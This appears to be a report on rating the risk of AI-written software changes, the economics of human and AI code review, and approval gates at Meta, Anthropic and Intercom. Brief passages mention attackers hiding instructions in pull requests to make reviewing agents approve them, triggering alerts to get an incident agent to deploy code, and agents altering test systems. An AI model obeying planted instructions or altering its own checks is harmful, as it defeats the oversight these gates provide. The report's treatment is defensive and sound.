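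A change to database permissions caused an outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that the company sends to every machine in its network every few minutes. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software that routes traffic, and that software began to fail. An automatic test detected the problem within minutes, but engineers at first suspected an attack and took about three hours to restore most traffic. Cloudflare was applying the permission change gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which made the fault harder to diagnose.

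None of the three companies attributes the faulty change to AI. CrowdStrike says the rules came from its detection engineers and are separate from the AI in its product. Google's report does not mention AI. Cloudflare's oversized file fed a machine-learning model that identifies bots, but the company does not describe AI as involved in the permission change or the query. The outages are relevant here because people rated those changes as routine, and a team that lets agents edit configuration could easily make the same mistake more often.

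A change's rating should reflect the fastest route its effects can take. Cloudflare's permission change looked local and gradual, but its output went everywhere within minutes. A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December, also followed a near-instant configuration change. InfoQ (2026) reports that this outage affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since acknowledged that near-instant deployment is useful but "rarely necessary". It decided to release configuration in stages, as it does code, with each team defining what counts as success and what to do if a release fails. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the work was complete.

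### What lowers a rating

Staged rollout, feature flags and rollback can all lower a change's rating. Staged rollout and feature flags reduce its reach. A feature flag is a switch that turns new behaviour on for chosen users without a new release, and it also lets engineers turn the behaviour off quickly. Rollback improves reversibility by returning a system to its previous version.

If the engineer releases the hypothetical invoice fix to 1% of customers (400 people) and checks on Saturday morning that their bills arrived, the score for reach falls from 2 to 1 and the score for time to detection falls from 3 to 2. No part now scores 3, so the fix rates low.

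That rating applies only while the fix stays at 1%. If the provider works normally on Friday night, all 400 bills will arrive, and she won't have learned what happens when the provider fails. Expanding to 40,000 customers based on that result would repeat Google's mistake of trusting a rollout that never ran the faulty code. She needs to cause a failure on purpose, for example by disconnecting the provider while the service handles a few test invoices. Google says a feature flag would have exposed its fault in staging, a trial environment.

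Each stage must also last longer than the fault takes to show. An hour at 1% is long enough to catch a change that crashes machines, but not one that loses bills nobody expects until the end of the month. After its outage, CrowdStrike added stages to the rollout of its rules, with a wait at each stage to collect data before the next.

Rolling back a change often doesn't undo its effects. Switching off the invoice fix, for example, would not send the missing bills. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but ten days passed before about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. Recovery can take longer than expected even when a team has prepared an off switch. Google had built a "red button" to disable the new policy checks, and used it everywhere within 40 minutes. In one large region, however, so many programs restarted together that they overloaded the database they relied on,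 and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. A team should therefore base its reversibility score on how long a full recovery took in a rehearsal, and give no credit for a rollback it has never tried.

The damage a change could do also depends on when it is released. Meta holds back the riskiest 5% of diffs at weekends because fewer engineers are available to handle incidents. If the invented invoice fix were released on a Saturday, its detection score of 2 would depend on someone being willing to count bills that day.

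Meta lets authors offer safeguards of this kind in place of extra review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a process that assigns an additional reviewer to diffs in the top 5% by DRS. Authors can clear the warning with that reviewer's approval or a plan for safe rollback, such as putting the new behaviour behind a flag, or they can override it by giving a reason. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 diffs, the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56% under this process, and reviewing time rose by 0.45%. The trial excluded configuration changes.

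### Why small changes need a combined limit

A team that rates every change separately can still accept far more risk than it meant to. If each change has a chance *p* of causing an incident, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* changes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A single change with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident hardly needs discussion, but at 2,000 such changes a day, the chance of at least one incident is about 18% each day and 63% over five days.

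One mistaken instruction can make an agent repeat the same fault in hundreds of places, which is a reason to limit changes from each source as well as the total. Adams and colleagues describe such limits at Meta, where each runbook (a prepared prompt for one type of change) has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs merged without human review, depending on its record. Meta says the caps are meant to stop any one runbook from flooding the queue, but they also limit how far faults from a bad prompt can spread before someone notices.

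Small changes can also combine to do harm that none would do alone. Google's new code caused no harm for two weeks, and the blank policy fields would have been harmless without it. Someone rating each change separately could reasonably have rated both low. A limit should also count the unverified changes that have built up in each system. The invented company might allow five in the invoice service before an engineer has to read them together. It might also allow only one in rollout at a time, so that if bills go missing, the engineer knows which change to undo.

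## Calculating whether review is worth its cost

The invented invoice fix rates medium if it goes to all 40,000 customers at once, but the rating doesn't tell the engineer whether to wait until Monday for her colleague. To decide that, she can compare what his review would save with what it would cost. The saving depends on three numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the change contains a harmful defect, meaning one that would cause a real loss after release
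- *d*, the share of such defects that the review would catch and stop
- *L*, the loss that such a defect would cause

Averaged over many similar changes, releasing without review loses *p* × *L* per change. Review stops a share *d* of the defects, which leaves a loss of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The difference is *p* × *d* × *L*, so review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of review + cost of delay

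Suppose the engineer estimates *p* at 2% and *d* at 0.4. She estimates *L* at $15,000, which includes finding and resending lost invoices, as well as losses from customers who pay late or never. Her colleague would need 40 minutes to review the fix, which costs $60, and waiting for him would mean another weekend of duplicate invoices, which would cost $200 in complaints and refunds. His review is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × $15,000 = $120 and costs $260, so she should release the fix without it. Review would break even if *L* were $260 / (0.02 × 0.4) = $32,500.

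Most of the cost comes from delay. If her colleague could read the fix within the hour, review would cost little more than $60, and she should ask for it.

The answer also changes with the size of the loss, as these invented cases show. All three use the same *p* and *d*.

| Case | Loss | Value of review | Cost of review and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fix, released to everyone | $15,000 | $120 | $260 |
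| Invoice fix, limited by a flag to 5% of customers | $750 | $6 | $260 |
| Irreversible deletion of customer records | $2 million | $16,000 | $260 |

The flag makes review almost worthless because it limits a fault to 2,000 customers, assuming the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of customers affected. Like the lower rating, the $6 figure applies only until she widens the release. For the deletion, review is worth about 60 times its cost.

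If a team routinely skips review and its agents produce 500 such fixes a month, about ten will contain a harmful defect, four of which review would have caught. Those four failures cost $60,000 a month, while reviewing all 500 fixes would cost $130,000, so skipping review is still cheaper by the formula. But the company should expect roughly one failure a week that a colleague would have caught, and its managers should know this before adopting the policy. Putting every fix behind a 5% flag would cut the preventable loss to $3,000 a month.

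### How often AI-written changes do harm

The 2% is invented, and published defect rates are hard to use in its place. Many studies count warnings from static analysis tools, most of which would never cost anyone money. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), such a tool found defects in 55.47% of human-written Python samples. Its warnings about AI-written samples included unused arguments and classes with too few public methods. A team that used 55% for *p* would review nearly everything.

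*Between the Commits* (2026) looks for actual mistakes in session transcripts from a codebase that Claude wrote entirely. In about 105 instances of code generation, Claude corrected an error in the program four times (3.8%) and an error in a test eight times (7.6%) before committing. Four errors are too few to give a reliable rate. Checks had also already caught these errors, whereas *p* concerns those still present when a reviewer would start reading.

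The largest dataset comes from *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), in which Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google followed 3.52 million changes at a large company between April 2025 and April 2026. Logs showed which parts of each change came from AI tools. AI-generated C++ failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written C++, but developers reverted it about 0.9 times as often.

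The AI-written changes had been through review, so their low revert rate does not show that such changes are safe to merge unread. Before submission, authors had to resolve 1.92 times as many reviewer comments on AI-generated changes as on human-written ones. The revert rate therefore reflects the defects left after review, and is closer to *p* × (1 − *d*) than to *p*. The two groups also differed in size, with a median of 89 changed lines for AI-generated changes and 33 for human-written ones. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the result, though Tran and colleagues also report an unfavorable finding, that functions written mostly by AI came to use 5% to 8% more computing resources.

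In contrast, a New Relic survey found that AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as peer-reviewed human code, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, so it benefits from this finding. Most of the teams surveyed said they often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line. The difference may therefore be due as much to missing review as to who wrote the code.

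*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether developers at one company had to repair AI-written work more often. Within seven days of an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But these developers were busier in general, and were also more likely to open pull requests that added features. After accounting for that extra activity, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The paper calls its result suggestive because it could not establish whether a later fix repaired the earlier change.

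The rate also depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found signs of hard-coded passwords and other credentials in 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests, 2.2% of humans' and 0.5% of those from Codex and Cursor. A team also cannot infer a low *p* from how readily its developers accept an agent's work, because *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that higher acceptance rates and faster merges did not consistently go with better code.

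A team's own incident history is usually a better starting point. If its past changes were reviewed, dividing their incident rate by 1 − *d* gives an estimate of the rate without review. In Meta's 2023 test, about 1 diff in 600 caused an incident. If review there caught 40% of harmful defects, *p* would be roughly 0.28%, and review of the invoice fix would be worth about $17.

### How much review catches

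The engineer's value of 0.4 for *d* is reasonable for simple, visible bugs. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a Java change containing two planted bugs. Of these, 52 found one bug, 50 found the other, and 30 found neither. Reviewers found one of the bugs more often when its file came first (61%) than when it came last (36%).

Both bugs were visible in the code, and the participants did not know the system. A colleague who knows the invoice service might do better, but the fault in the fix is harder to see because the diff does not show when the service marks an invoice as sent.

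Slower review can catch more defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an early IBM study in which formal inspection caught 82% of the defects found in a released product. That process had several stages, including preparation and a meeting, so it would take far more than 40 minutes of one colleague's time. The percentage leaves out defects that nobody found.

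AI review is now cheap enough to change the calculation. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the merge, and people reported the other half afterwards. The agents were not told that the changes contained bugs. The five highest-ranked comments from the best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of $2.97. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

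Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the diff alone, and more of them required knowledge of the project to find. Agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and only 8% of their steps ran code. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Every change in the test contained a known bug, so the results provide little evidence of how often the agents would raise false alarms on sound code.

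AI review is particularly weak at checking business rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a field, such as a flat tax rate where the rules required brackets. Detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug. In all five reviews of a faulty interest-rate calculation, the model raised an unrelated concern about sorting and judged the method correct. Each experiment used only five functions, too few to establish a general detection rate, but the meaning of "sent" in the invoice service is the same kind of unwritten convention.

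A reviewer can also find a defect and still accept the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude models plausible but incorrect patches to judge. At one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The models may have decided that the issue did not require the behaviour in question. In the formula, a defect counts towards *d* only if someone fixes it or blocks the change, so a team should not take *d* directly from a benchmark that counts comments.

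Clinton says that Anthropic's automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This is a vendor's estimate about its own product, and he does not explain how the company made it. Anthropic's review agents can look up past incidents, and he does not say whether the company hid the relevant records from them during the test. But these bugs had already got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time, so they were probably harder than average to catch.

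Even with *d* at one third, an AI review of the fix in the invoice example is worth $100. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) puts the average price of its review service at $15 to $25 and the average wait at 20 minutes, so the engineer should run an AI review on Friday afternoon whether or not she waits for her colleague. Anthropic also says that its engineers mark under 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this is another vendor figure, and it doesn't count wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking.

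### The dispute over human review

After an AI review, a colleague's review helps only by catching bugs the AI missed. In Yang and colleagues' results, human reviewers caught about half of the bugs, and the best agent found 79.6% of those. People therefore added the other 20.4%, or about 10% of all the bugs. Together, people and the agent found 82.1% of all the bugs. With 0.10 as a rough estimate of *d*, the colleague's review of the invoice fix is worth about $30, less than the cost of his time even if he is available immediately.

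The 10% figure depends on how the researchers built the test. They chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and bugs that reviewers had missed, which fixed the human detection rate at 50% in advance. In a private codebase where agents miss more, a knowledgeable colleague could add much more than 10%.

Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks that the balance has already tipped. *The End of Code Review* is a position paper with no new data, and it makes three main claims:

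- Agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. They can find defects, enforce style, look for security holes and explain a change to anyone who asks.
- Having agents write code and people approve it gives false assurance. The code looks right and the tests pass, so reviewers approve it without the effort that real scrutiny would take, and the queue grows as agents get faster.
- As agents catch more, fewer defects remain for a person to find, while a person's time costs as much as before. Monperrus argues that mandatory human review of routine changes is therefore no longer worth its cost.

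He would still require people to approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. This is less radical than his title and close to what the formula implies. At *d* = 0.10, a colleague's review is worth about $30 for the invoice fix but $4,000 for the $2 million deletion.

The claim about false assurance is harder to reconcile with the exceptions. If people cannot meaningfully review an agent's code, their approval is of little use for high-risk changes either, unless they review those changes differently. Tran and colleagues' data suggest that reviewers can remain attentive, since they raised nearly twice as many blocking comments on AI-generated changes. Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request to make a reviewing agent approve it, and that no defence fully prevents this. An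 agent's *d* could therefore fall to almost zero for malicious changes, however well it detects ordinary bugs. Adding agents would not necessarily catch the missed defects, since Monperrus himself found, in an experiment with Ron and Baudry, that different agents often fail on the same inputs.

Yang and colleagues are stricter than he is. They would leave people out only for small, narrowly defined changes with minor consequences, and they want an accountable person to make the final decision on anything consequential. They found that people were better than agents at noticing problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared review practices across 1.02 million pull requests. In many projects, involving agents was associated with faster decisions but not with better review.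 The study measured quality by warning signs in the process, such as changes of more than 500 lines, so it doesn't show whether more bugs got through.

Another reply, the essay *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* by a developer who runs several review agents, accepts most of Monperrus's case about inspection but disputes what remains for people to do. It argues that agents can check code against a specification but cannot decide whether the specification is right, so people should spend less time reading diffs and more time defining what a change must achieve. The invoice fix supports this, because the error was in the engineer's idea of what "sent" meant. But people often discover that a specification is wrong by reading the code that follows it, so defining the change cannot be fully separated from reading the code.

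Michaela Greiler co-wrote a 2015 paper, *Code reviews do not find bugs*, that Monperrus cites to support his case. Her proposal, *SCOPE*, keeps human review but divides the work into up to four stages, including separate reviews by an agent, the developer and an independent person. In an early evaluation, teams judged that two or three stages were enough for many changes. Similarly, members of Anthropic's Claude Code team, quoted by Willison (2026), would ask what could go wrong with a change and which check is best able to catch it, rather than whether a person has read the code.

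### Where the calculation fails

An average is a good guide when a company makes the same kind of decision many times and can afford the occasional loss. Suppose the invented company has $1 million in reserve. It could pay the $40,000 expected loss from an unreviewed deletion, but the actual loss would be either nothing or $2 million, which would bankrupt it. Review helps less than its $16,000 value suggests, because it only lowers the chance of bankruptcy from 2% to 1.2%. The company should make a tested backup before deleting anything, so that the loss is no longer permanent.

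The loss may also be impossible to estimate with any confidence. The engineer's $15,000 is a guess based on an ordinary bad weekend. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that a fault would cost $5,000 and a 10% chance that it would cost $400,000, the average is $44,500 and her colleague's review is worth $356, more than its cost. The rare case accounts for most of that average, but people tend to leave it out when they picture a typical fault. Asking whether a fault could plausibly cost more than the break-even figure of $32,500 is often easier than estimating the loss. If nobody can rule that out, the team should get the review or limit the release.

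A company can also get the answer wrong by counting only its own losses. If the invoice fix fails, some customers may have their accounts suspended for not paying bills they never received. An average cost of $1 for each of the 40,000 customers would raise the total loss to $55,000 and the value of review to $440, even though the company may never pay the added $40,000. The cost of review can also fall on other people. Agarwal and colleagues describe a concern among open-source developers that people who submit low-quality AI-generated code leave the work of checking it to volunteer maintainers.

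Finally, the formula leaves out the value of what people learn from reading code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped developers complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When the developers later had to extend the work without an agent, most of the advantage disappeared. Monperrus answers that agents can explain code on demand, though he accepts that teams may lose the informal conversations in which people share what they know.

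This loss is small for any one change, but it builds up. If nobody reads 500 fixes a month, engineers will take longer to diagnose the next failure and become worse at reviewing the changes that still need a person. Skipping review today can therefore lower *d* later. A team can allow for this by adding the value of what the reviewer would learn to the left side of the formula. For the invoice fix, before any AI review, that value would have to exceed $140 to justify waiting for the colleague. It might well do so if only the engineer understands the invoice service, but probably not if five others already know it well.

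## Choosing to block, to allow with written acceptance, or to allow automatically

The engineer with the invoice fix worked out what one review of one change was worth. A company whose agents produce 500 such fixes a month can't repeat that calculation every time, so it needs rules that settle most cases in advance. There are three to choose from:

- Block. A change can't go live until an independent reviewer approves it.
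- Written acceptance. A change can go live without independent review if a named person with authority accepts the risk in writing.
- Automatic approval. A change can go live without anyone deciding about it individually, provided it meets the conditions of a policy that someone with authority accepted beforehand.

Software can enforce each of these three choices with a gate, a check that stops a change until it meets stated conditions. A company can use different rules for different changes. Meta, Anthropic and Intercom all block some changes and approve others automatically.

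### Blocking until someone reviews the change

Blocking is the safest default, because nothing goes live if everyone is busy or asleep. It also keeps duties separate, and colleagues learn from the changes they read. Its price is waiting, which grows much faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average number of days from submission to approval is

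1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of changes the team can review per day and *λ* is the number that arrive. Suppose the invented company's engineers can review 25 changes a day. With 20 arriving, a change takes a fifth of a day on average. With 24 arriving it takes a full day, so 20% more work has made the wait five times as long. At 25 or more, the queue never stops growing.

Agents' changes seem to wait longest for review. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report on the analysis, says agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long as others. Even in the best-performing organisations, only 79% of agents' pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. One likely reason is that an agent's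 pull request may have no clear owner to chase a reviewer.

When the review queue gets long enough, people bypass it. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, Faros AI, another vendor of engineering data, found that pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3% over two years. If the gate prevents merging without review, reviewers may approve changes without reading them. *AI is approving our pull requests*, by Intercom, which makes customer service software, describes people glancing at a diff, skimming the description and clicking approve. Intercom considers this more dangerous than a backlog, which is a reasonable view because a backlog is at least visible.

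Formal committees can end up approving nearly everything too. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Firms commonly sent major changes to a change advisory board, a committee that must approve them before release. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and some rejected none all year. Of the major changes, 3.8% caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are more complex, and engineers may have fixed or withdrawn weak proposals before the meeting, so the higher rate doesn't show that the boards were useless. But a firm whose board never refuses anything has little evidence that the board is checking the changes.

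The best-known case against such boards comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software teams. Its 2019 research found that teams needing outside approval, by a board or senior manager, delivered software more slowly, and it found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. It also found support for the idea that slow approval could make failures more common, because teams save up their work and release it in larger, riskier batches. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book from the same line of research, goes further and calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*).

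That verdict is stronger than the evidence, which is only correlational. A company with fragile systems may add approvals because it keeps having outages. DORA itself lists adding process after stability problems as a common mistake, and that practice could produce the same correlation. The FCA's findings are also more mixed. Firms with long-established governance arrangements had fewer failures, but so did firms with smaller, more frequent releases, as DORA would predict.

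DORA recommends peer review, supported by automated tests, as the replacement for the board. Peer review was the quick alternative in 2019, but AI has since put pressure on it. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from March 2026, describes a "verification tax", in which developers spend the time they saved writing code on auditing it. At a company that followed DORA's advice, changes may now wait for engineers as they once waited for the board.

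### Accepting the risk in writing

Written acceptance suits a change that is worth releasing before anyone can review it. Someone has to consider the specific change, know what remains unchecked, and decide whether to release it. That person can also attach conditions, such as limiting the hypothetical invoice fix to 1% of customers.

Written acceptance works for occasional decisions. If a risk owner spends ten minutes on each of 500 fixes a month, acceptance takes 83 hours, about half her working time. She will probably start copying her last reason and clicking through. If she spends ten seconds on each fix, the company effectively has automatic approval without the limits that a proper policy would set. It also has 500 records that could mislead a manager into believing someone thought about each change.

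Identical reasons, no refusals and no added conditions are warning signs that a risk owner is accepting risks carelessly. None of them proves it, since engineers may be submitting only sensible requests. But if a team keeps accepting the same risk for the same kind of change, it should either write a policy for that kind of change or find out why no reviewer is ever available. The invented company might allow each risk owner five acceptances a week and treat a sixth as a sign that something needs fixing.

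### Allowing changes under a policy

With automatic approval, people make one careful decision that covers thousands of changes. They can estimate the total loss they are accepting, choose the conditions in advance without time pressure, and apply them consistently. Reviewers then have more time for the changes that need them.

The danger is that the policy widens without anyone deciding that it should. Sometimes a team relaxes a threshold because nothing has gone wrong yet. The number of changes under an unaltered threshold can also grow, or agents can start doing different work that still fits the approved description. These effects multiply. If a company extends automatic approval from the 25% of changes with the lowest predicted risk to the lowest 50%, while the total number of changes grows by half, three times as many changes go live automatically. The added changes are also riskier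 on average, because they include changes with higher predicted risk than the original 25%.

An edit to the policy affects every later change, so it should get a high blast radius rating even if it changes only one number. The team should block the edit until someone independent has reviewed it. A cap on the total number of automatic approvals and an expiry date for the policy would also force someone to review any growth in automatic approvals that nobody had decided on.

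### Matching the rule to the change

Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its blast radius. Blast radius is a good guide to how much checking to ask for, but a team also needs to know how much checking a change has already had before deciding whether it can go live now. The table below combines both as a suggested starting point, though a bank or a hospital would reasonably be stricter.

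| Blast radius | Verified | Partly verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | Allow automatically | Allow automatically if a policy names this kind of change; otherwise require written acceptance |
| Medium | Release | Require written acceptance | Block until a check at least partly verifies it |
| High | Release in stages | Block until verified | Block until verified |

There is little reason to accept a medium-rated change with no independent check, because an AI review is quick and cheap. After that review, a person can decide whether to accept any risk it left unresolved. For high-rated changes, even a good partial check leaves too much at stake. In the invented example, deleting the customer records could bankrupt the company, so nobody should be able to release that change by accepting the risk in writing.

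The invoice fix, which is partly verified, shows how a safeguard can change which rule applies. If the fix is released to everyone, it is rated medium and needs written acceptance. If it is limited to 1% of customers and someone counts the bills the next morning, it is rated low and could go out automatically. The gate must stop her from widening the release without a new decision, because otherwise she could release a medium-rated change under the rule for low-rated ones.

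### Emergency changes

Sometimes delaying a change does more damage than the change itself is likely to do. The FCA defines emergency changes as those that firms must make as quickly as possible, often in response to an incident. Firms usually speed up some of their normal checks for these changes.

New code should rarely be the first response to an incident. Suppose that early on Saturday the invented invoice service starts sending every customer another duplicate invoice every ten minutes. The engineer can pause outgoing mail, which stops the harm and is easy to undo, or she can go back to the previous version, which at least has a track record in production. An agent may offer a plausible fix within minutes, but it would be reasoning about a system that is already misbehaving, and she would have no time to find out what it had misunderstood.

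If neither option works, the formula for the value of review still applies with different numbers. Suppose delay costs $2,000 an hour, and the chance of a harmful defect has risen to 10% because everyone is rushing. If a defect would cost $15,000 and a review catches 40% of defects, the review is worth $600. A full 40-minute review would cost more than that, about $1,333 in delay and $60 in wages. Having a colleague spend ten minutes on only the riskiest lines would cost about $350, which would be worth it if the colleague caught at least 23% of harmful defects. An AI review can run at the same time and continue after the release.

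In an emergency, written acceptance can replace a block, as long as someone does the missing review soon afterwards. The acceptance can be a single sentence in the incident channel. It should cover only the change that stops the harm, because engineers under pressure tend to add other improvements while they have the file open.

The FCA found that 1.5% of emergency changes led to a new incident, slightly below the rate for other changes. But the FCA points out that an incident was often already open, so further harm may not have counted as a new one. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of the total, but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA links heavy use to old infrastructure, which breaks more often. A team with a share that high should also check whether people are calling changes emergencies to avoid the queue. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to handle emergencies too.

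Agents need the same limits in an emergency as at any other time. If Anthropic let its incident agent deploy its own fixes, an attacker might be able to get a change released by triggering an alert.

### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is the most fully described system for automatic approval. It merges some diffs without a person reading them first. Adams and colleagues describe a series of stages, and a diff that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

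1. Eligibility by source. RADAR first sorts diffs by who or what produced them. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. If fixed rules determine every edit, engineers approve the codemod once and its diffs skip the later AI review. If a language model writes the edits, RADAR assesses each diff. A runbook (a prepared prompt) also needs a good record over the past 60 days: no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and enough merged diffs to judge. For human-written diffs, the author must have a suitable role or recent experience and belong to a team with an on-call rotation.

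2. Exclusions. RADAR leaves out open-source code, code that needs additional reviewers, and code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents can't alter the testing system unseen.

3. Risk threshold. The diff's predicted risk, from the Diff Risk Score, must fall below the limit for its source. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits.

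4. AI review. A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety or risk. Removing unused code, fixing formatting and adding tests count as safe. Logic errors, security holes and large structural changes count as risks, and a single one sends the diff to a person. To pass, every part of the diff must fall into a safe category, and the model must rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

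5. Delay before landing. An approved diff from an automated source waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

6. Deferred review. This applies to human-written diffs. If one passes, its author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a diff that meets those needs no human review at all. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

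Most diffs that pass are partly verified, because a separate model that could block them has read them. No such model has read the diffs from rule-based codemods, though someone examined the program that made them. Meta calls its checks on human-written diffs "RADAR Verification", so its engineers may describe a diff as verified before any colleague has seen it.

The track record is checked before the AI review, so a runbook that has recently caused trouble can't get through just because the model is confident. The exclusions are simple rules that no score can override. The value of the delay is harder to judge. It lets people refuse, but that helps only if someone looks, and Meta introduced RADAR because its engineers couldn't keep up.

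### What RADAR's results can show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, handling up to 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that its diffs have one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other diffs.

These ratios don't show that automatic approval is safer than human review, because RADAR picks the diffs least likely to cause trouble. Sorting alone made a large difference in Meta's 2023 test of the risk score, where the half of the diffs that the language model ranked safest had about one eighth the incident rate of the other half. RADAR also excludes sensitive code, requires runbooks to have a clean record and rejects anything its AI reviewer finds risky, so the remaining diffs should have a very low incident rate whoever reviews them.

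Human reviewers might have caught more faults in the same diffs, or fewer. Meta could find out by randomly sending some eligible diffs to RADAR and others to human reviewers, and comparing the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs at random. They say experts examined every incident by hand, and a footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. If so, that is better evidence than the ratios, although the experts already knew that each diff had caused an incident.

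The ratios also use all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including roughly 200,000 that it did not land. Some of those may have gone to human reviewers, and others may never have merged. If every revert and incident came from the 331,720 that RADAR did land, the figures would still be low, at about one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents.

A team considering a similar policy would find the actual incident rate more useful than the ratio, but Meta doesn't publish it. As a rough guide, one fiftieth of the 2023 rate of 1 in 600 is 1 in 30,000, or about 18 incidents among the diffs that RADAR reviewed. A company might well accept that to spare its reviewers hundreds of thousands of diffs, depending on whether the incidents were brief faults or day-long outages.

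RADAR also shows how a policy can widen. Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not reduce safety, but they report revert and incident rates only for the whole rollout, not separately for before and after the change. One organisation within Meta went further and set its threshold for automated diffs so loosely that the risk score effectively no longer applies, so screening depends mostly on the AI reviewer. Both changes were deliberate, but Meta published no evidence that the newly eligible diffs were as safe as the old ones.

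The time savings are also hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%". This cannot be literal, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be about 70%. They also report a 35% reduction in the time diffs spend waiting for and undergoing review. That figure is possible, but RADAR handles simpler diffs, which people might have reviewed quickly anyway.

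### Anthropic's tiers and Intercom's approvals

Anthropic divides its codebase into tiers by risk and decides how much to automate in each. Some codebases require human approval for every change. Anthropic therefore relies more on where the code is than Meta, which scores each diff. Like file-path rules, this approach sends some trivial edits to people, but an agent can less easily get around it by making a change look harmless. Clinton doesn't say how many tiers there are or what share of changes falls into each.

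New AI reviewers at Anthropic start in what Clinton calls shadow mode. They post comments, and a person decides whether to approve the change, until people trust the reviewers enough to let them approve changes. Meta's 60-day requirement for runbooks has a similar purpose. Anthropic also logs the reasons for every automatic approval, and people check a sample.

Anthropic has also widened its permissions. Claude assesses the security of proposed projects, and once the security team was satisfied with Claude's judgement, the team let other teams approve their own projects if Claude rated them low risk. If Claude wrongly rates a project low risk, the project skips the human review that might have caught the mistake. RADAR's AI review has the same problem. A team can limit it by keeping some exclusions that don't depend on a model's assessment, as Meta does with financial code and Anthropic does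 with certain whole codebases.

At Intercom, agents are involved in over 93% of pull requests in the two main codebases, and AI approves over 19% with no human reviewer. Separate agents check different aspects of each change, such as whether it matches its description and whether its logic is correct. They do not approve large changes, which encourages engineers to split up their work. Any engineer can ask for a human review. The engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, so someone is still responsible for the code even if no colleague has read it.

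In a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, Intercom did not have to revert any of those that AI approved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the true revert rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no reverts in 100. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that merge time at Customer.io, which makes marketing software, fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, with no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. But at Meta's 2023 incident rate, 500 ordinary diffs would cause no incidents about 43% of the time.

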